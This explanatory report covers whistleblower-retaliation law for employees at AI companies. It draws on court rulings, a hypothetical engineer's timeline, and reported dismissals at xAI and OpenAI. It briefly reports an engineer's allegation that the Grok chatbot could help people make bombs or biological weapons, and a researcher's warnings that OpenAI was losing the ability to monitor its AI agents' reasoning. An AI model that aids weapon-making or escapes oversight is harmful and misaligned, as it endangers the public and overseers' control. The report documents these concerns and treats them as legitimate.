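Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify to investors that his reports gave his independent views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to slant the reports. The supervisor, who had recently given him a very good review, told him to write what the traders wanted and then recommended removing him from the team. UBS fired Murray in February 2012, citing cost cuts.

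A jury awarded Murray about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that he didn't have to. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employer retaliates if it treats someone worse because of a protected report, even without hostility. So if Ines's manager likes her and removes her in the sincere belief that someone so worried about the product would be happier elsewhere, that can still be retaliation.

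The ruling did not end Murray's case. In February 2025, thirteen years after his dismissal, the appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors that a contributing factor could be anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. A report must actually have contributed to it. "Contributing factor" is a low standard, but the courts were still arguing about exactly how low it is.

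Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG in southern California. He said his supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so the shop couldn't return it. Lawson reported this twice through an anonymous hotline and told the supervisor he would not do it. PPG stopped the practice but left the supervisor in charge of Lawson, and later fired him for missing his sales targets. A federal judge dismissed his claim because he had not shown that the targets were a pretext.

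In 2022 the California Supreme Court ruled that the judge had used the wrong test. An employee suing under section 1102.5 can admit that the employer's complaint about their work is true and still win. They have to show only that the report contributed to the decision. The employer must then prove that it would have made the same decision because of the poor work alone. This matters to people like Ines because almost every employee has missed a deadline at some point.

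### California's 90-day presumption

Since January 2024, California law has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected acts. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of another reason, and the statute doesn't specify how much evidence that takes.

The presumption appears in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which also covers retaliation for the reports of lawbreaking that section 1102.5 protects. SB 53's protection for people who report a catastrophic danger is in a separate chapter, which section 98.6 doesn't list. An employee who reported such a danger but no broken law therefore probably can't use the presumption.

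Nor does a dismissal become lawful on the 91st day. The employee then simply has to prove the link without the presumption.

Timing is weak evidence of retaliation against a safety team member who writes warnings every month, but much better evidence if the employee has made only one report in three years.

### A timeline for Ines

Suppose Ines works in California. Her memo of 1 June described a danger but named no law, so the company can argue that section 1102.5 doesn't protect it. In July she sends the memo to the board and adds that the company may be breaking the state's rule on crisis protocols for companion chatbots. She also copies her manager, which matters because section 1102.5 protects reports to supervisors but may not protect reports to outside directors.

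| Date | What the records show | Whom they help |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Her annual review rates her work as strong | Ines |
| 1 June | She sends the first memo | Ines, because it shows what her manager knew, though it may not be a protected report |
| 22 June | Her manager notes that she missed a deadline | The company, because the note is older than the July memo |
| 10 July | She writes to the board, copies her manager and names a law | Ines |
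| 13 July | Her manager writes to HR: "She's gone to the board now. What are our options?" | Ines |
| 27 July | The finance department tells every product team to cut posts | The company |
| 10 August | Her manager puts her on the list because of the missed deadline, but keeps two engineers who missed more | Mostly Ines |
| 24 August | The company dismisses her and 11 other people | The company, because the other 11 had made no reports |
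| 14 September | The company advertises for an engineer to maintain the memory feature | Ines |

The dismissal comes 45 days after the July memo, so Ines can use the presumption. She probably doesn't need it if she gets the message of 13 July, but she will see that message only if she sues and the company has to hand it over. When she leaves, she has her review, her diary and her memory of the two memos. Her lawyer can write to the company immediately and tell it to preserve the rest of the evidence. A judge can penalise a company that deletes messages after such a letter.

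The company's defence depends on showing that it would have cut Ines anyway. If her manager had ranked the whole team on 30 June, before the memo to the board, and the company then cut everyone in the bottom five, including Ines, it would have a strong case. A ranking from 10 August is much weaker evidence, because by then the manager had asked HR about his options. The two engineers who kept their jobs are a serious problem for the company, because the reason it gave for cutting Ines applied even more to them.

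The 22 June note also shows why people should keep doing their ordinary work well while they press a concern. A manager who wants to get rid of someone will look for a real fault, which is harder to rebut than an invented one.

### Devin Kim's suit against xAI and SpaceX

Devin Kim joined Elon Musk's company xAI as an engineer in April 2024, and the company dismissed him on 15 September 2025. He sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX, in a California court on 9 June 2026. No court has tested his account.

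In Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), Kim alleges that he began complaining in December 2024 that xAI gave safety too little money and attention. He says he warned in January and July 2025 that xAI's chatbot, Grok, could help people make bombs or biological weapons. He says he also proposed stronger tests and said Grok should be trained to refuse such requests. His supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly responded to such warnings by saying "AI safety is useless."

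By Kim's account, he sent the legal department a written report in August on how Grok discriminated against certain racial groups, and Ba received a copy. He briefed Musk on Friday 12 September and planned to present his findings to the company's leaders the following week. That Monday evening, Ba told him that the safety project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim telephoned Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, who objected during the meeting. Hendrycks later told Kim that Ba had repeatedly changed his reason for the dismissal.

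If Kim can prove all this, he has good evidence on the later steps of a claim. Ba knew about the reports and made the decision, and the written report and Kim's briefing of Musk both fall within California's 90-day window. Employers who change their explanation also tend to lose credibility with juries.

But xAI's lawyers would have plenty to argue. On Kim's own account, Ba had put up with his complaints for nine months, and Kim moved to the safety team full-time that July. Hendrycks, his most important witness, co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president shortly before he sued. The defence will surely raise that connection with jurors.

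#### Why the case depends on older law

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three and a half months after the dismissal, and new statutes don't normally apply to past conduct. Kim therefore can't rely on its clause about catastrophic dangers, although a chatbot that helps people build biological weapons is close to what the legislators had in mind. Sarbanes-Oxley is unlikely to help either, because xAI was a private company at the time. His main claims are under sections 1102.5 and 98.6, so he has to show reasonable cause to believe that xAI was breaking a law, not only that Grok was dangerous.

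Kim's lawyers list several laws that might apply. One is a federal ban on giving bomb-making instructions to people who intend violence. That law requires knowing the person's intention, which is hard to show when a chatbot is answering strangers. Another is a passage in California's Government Code about discrimination by AI systems, but it reads more like a statement of policy than a rule a company can break. Consumer law may be more promising, because Kim says he believed xAI was misleading customers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased. He doesn't have to be right about any of these laws as long as his belief was reasonable. Still, his case would have been simpler if xAI had fired him in January.

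#### The response so far

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the suit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Neither company appears to have answered the allegations in detail since, and no court appears to have ruled on them.

Kim repeated his account to the New York City Council in October. Kang (2026) reports in *xAI Safety* that a SpaceX manager for government relations told the same hearing, "I do not know about that incident." The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said afterwards that she believed the manager was lying under oath. EFE's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX* reports that Menin was extremely concerned that the manager had avoided discussing the dismissal. But a government relations manager may well not know why a subsidiary fired an engineer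 a year earlier, so the answer is poor evidence for either side.

### The OpenAI executive who opposed "adult mode"

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would be able to write erotica for verified adults. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the plan, and OpenAI fired her in January 2026 after a leave of absence. A male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, according to Thubron's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She told the Journal that the discrimination allegation was "absolutely false".

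Sayidali and colleagues write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objecting to the launch and raising concerns about child safety. They present it as part of a pattern in the industry, but acknowledge that almost nobody can prove it was retaliation.

Outsiders know little more than the timing of the dismissal, which can't settle whether it was retaliation. Suppose that in any three months a company dismisses 1 in 100 executives for reasons unrelated to what they have said. If it also dismisses 1 in 100 of those who oppose a launch because they opposed it, about half the dismissals that follow an objection are retaliation. If it dismisses 1 in 20 for that reason, about five in six are. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often it dismisses executives for objecting. Journalists are also much more likely to report the dismissal of an executive who opposed something controversial than that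 of one who didn't.

Several facts would help a great deal:

- whether the colleague complained before or after Beiermeister objected to the plan;
- who decided to dismiss her, and what they knew about her objections;
- what the investigation found, and whether the investigator heard her side;
- how OpenAI had treated similar complaints about executives who supported the launch;
- whether other opponents of the plan kept their jobs.

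OpenAI has most of this information but has a legitimate reason not to publish it, since the colleague who complained has a right to privacy. Beiermeister could obtain much of it by suing. Until the information is public, an outsider who feels sure about the case is probably relying on their general opinion of OpenAI.

Both accounts could also be partly true. The colleague may have made an honest complaint that OpenAI would have handled with a warning if the fired employee had not objected to the launch. In that case her objections contributed to the dismissal, and the company would lose at the later steps unless it could prove it would have fired her anyway. She would still have to show at the first step that she had made a protected report. Opposing a lawful product because it seems unwise may not qualify, but a concern about children getting access to sexual material is more likely to.

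### Three researchers and their missing messages

Whether a dismissal was retaliatory is also hard to prove when the employer gives few details of its reason, as with the dismissals at OpenAI in autumn 2026. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI told him that the reason was his communication with METR, but only in conversation, with no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. OpenAI's statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces, refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published, but OpenAI did not describe this further breach.

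Constantin reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at another safety organisation. The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company. Disappearing messages are a sensible precaution against hackers, but in a dispute neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use the deleted chats to show whether anything was leaked. Greenblatt's testimony would then matter more than it should.

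In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. He also notes that OpenAI looked worse after Leopold Aschenbrenner described being told exactly why he was fired. Employers may conclude that giving no details is safer. That works in public, but in a lawsuit the company would have to give a reason under oath and keep to it. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to fire them.

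If a company tells an employee its reason for acting against her only in conversation, she can send an email the same day confirming what was said, from a personal account if she has already lost access to her work one. She then has a record of that reason if the company later gives a different one.

### What the figures can tell an employee

The best-known figure comes from Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, who studied corporate frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed because of the disclosure.

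This number is frightening, but it doesn't measure the risk Ines took when she wrote to her manager. It covers a few dozen cases at most, all of them frauds large enough to become public. It leaves out people who stayed anonymous and those whose companies quietly fixed the problem. The outcomes also come from the employees' own accounts. Some of the companies were collapsing, so many people who had reported nothing lost their jobs too.

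Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied the outcomes of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints in the law's first three years. Employees won only 3.6% of the cases that the Labor Department decided at the first stage, and 6.5% of those that went on to its judges. These figures don't count settlements, which may be the best result many employees get. Many employees lost because they had missed the deadline or worked for a company the law didn't cover. The figures are about twenty years old and are weak evidence of how often employers retaliate, but they show how easily an employee can lose before anyone looks at the employer's reasons.

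AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and infers that reporting internally "may actually increase" the risk. Neither this figure nor the SEC's similar one can support that inference by itself, because each also depends on how many people report internally. Suppose 1,000 employees report a problem, 950 of them inside the company first and 50 only to an outside authority. If one in ten in each group suffers retaliation, there are 95 internal cases and 5 outside ones, so internal reporters make up 95% of the cases although both groups face the same risk. Even if retaliation were twice as common among the 50, internal reporters would still make up about 90% of the cases.

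The result depends on what share of people report internally first, which nobody knows for AI companies. If 75% did, and they made up 90% of those who suffered retaliation, they would have faced three times the risk of people who went outside first. Some difference is plausible because a company can't punish someone for a confidential report to an agency if it never hears about the report. But the report may also bring in investigators, whose arrival prompts the company to search for its source. An employee choosing between the two routes would learn more from how her own company has treated the last few people who spoke up than from these figures.

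### What an employee stands to lose

Employees who are dismissed often lose more in equity than in salary. AI companies pay much of their compensation in equity that vests over several years, and employees who leave normally lose the part that hasn't vested. An engineer with $2 million in shares vesting evenly over four years loses $1.25 million if the company dismisses her after 18 months. Kim alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting, and is suing separately over that. Equity agreements may also let a company take back vested shares, so AIWI advises checking for such clauses before making a report.

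Dismissal can be much more urgent for an employee on a work visa. Someone in the United States on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, normally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change to a different status or leave the country. A retaliation case takes longer than that. She can continue it from abroad, but she may have lost her home and her children's places at school by the time she wins.

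Arbitration is a further obstacle. If a whistleblower signed an arbitration agreement before the dispute, the employer can generally enforce it for claims under California law, but not for claims under Sarbanes-Oxley. An arbitrator may decide faster than a court, but usually allows each side fewer requests for the other's documents. That favours the company, because the message that would prove Ines's case is on its servers. The hearing is also private, so the next employee who considers reporting will probably never learn how it went.

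The trial judge in Murray's case awarded him about $1.8 million in legal fees, roughly twice what the jury had given him. Employees who win can recover such fees under Sarbanes-Oxley and section 1102.5, but only at the end of the case. Many lawyers will work for a share of the winnings, but they will turn down a case that seems weak or worth too little, however badly the company behaved.

A company may offer severance pay on the day of the dismissal in return for a promise not to sue. Ines shouldn't sign until a lawyer has compared the offer with what her claim might be worth. She may still decide to accept, since six months' pay now can be better than a 30% chance of a larger sum in four years, especially for somebody with rent to pay.

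### Legal and financial help

The Labor Department investigates Sarbanes-Oxley complaints for free, and California's Labor Commissioner does the same for complaints under the state's Labor Code. An employee normally has 180 days to file with the Labor Department and a year to file with the Labor Commissioner. Neither agency acts as the employee's lawyer, and both have many other cases.

AIWI refers people to free lawyers through its Contact Hub and offers financial support through its Defense Grants for AI Whistleblowers. Psst.org, another nonprofit, supports technology industry whistleblowers. In Britain, the charity Protect gives free legal advice, and in Germany, Whistleblower-Netzwerk, which hosts AIWI, supports whistleblowers. A grant can pay for a consultation or some months of living costs, but charities are unlikely to replace $1 million in lost shares.

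Employees who still have their jobs can also report the retaliation. OpenAI's January 2026 policy includes a follow-up 30 to 45 days after the company closes a retaliation case, which AIWI counts as an improvement. The follow-up could reveal that a manager has started excluding the employee from meetings, but it would miss a bonus cut six months later, so she should keep her own dated notes for at least a year.

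She should find a lawyer and ask about grants before she expects trouble. Kim says HR took his laptop and cut off his access to every company system the evening Ba fired him.
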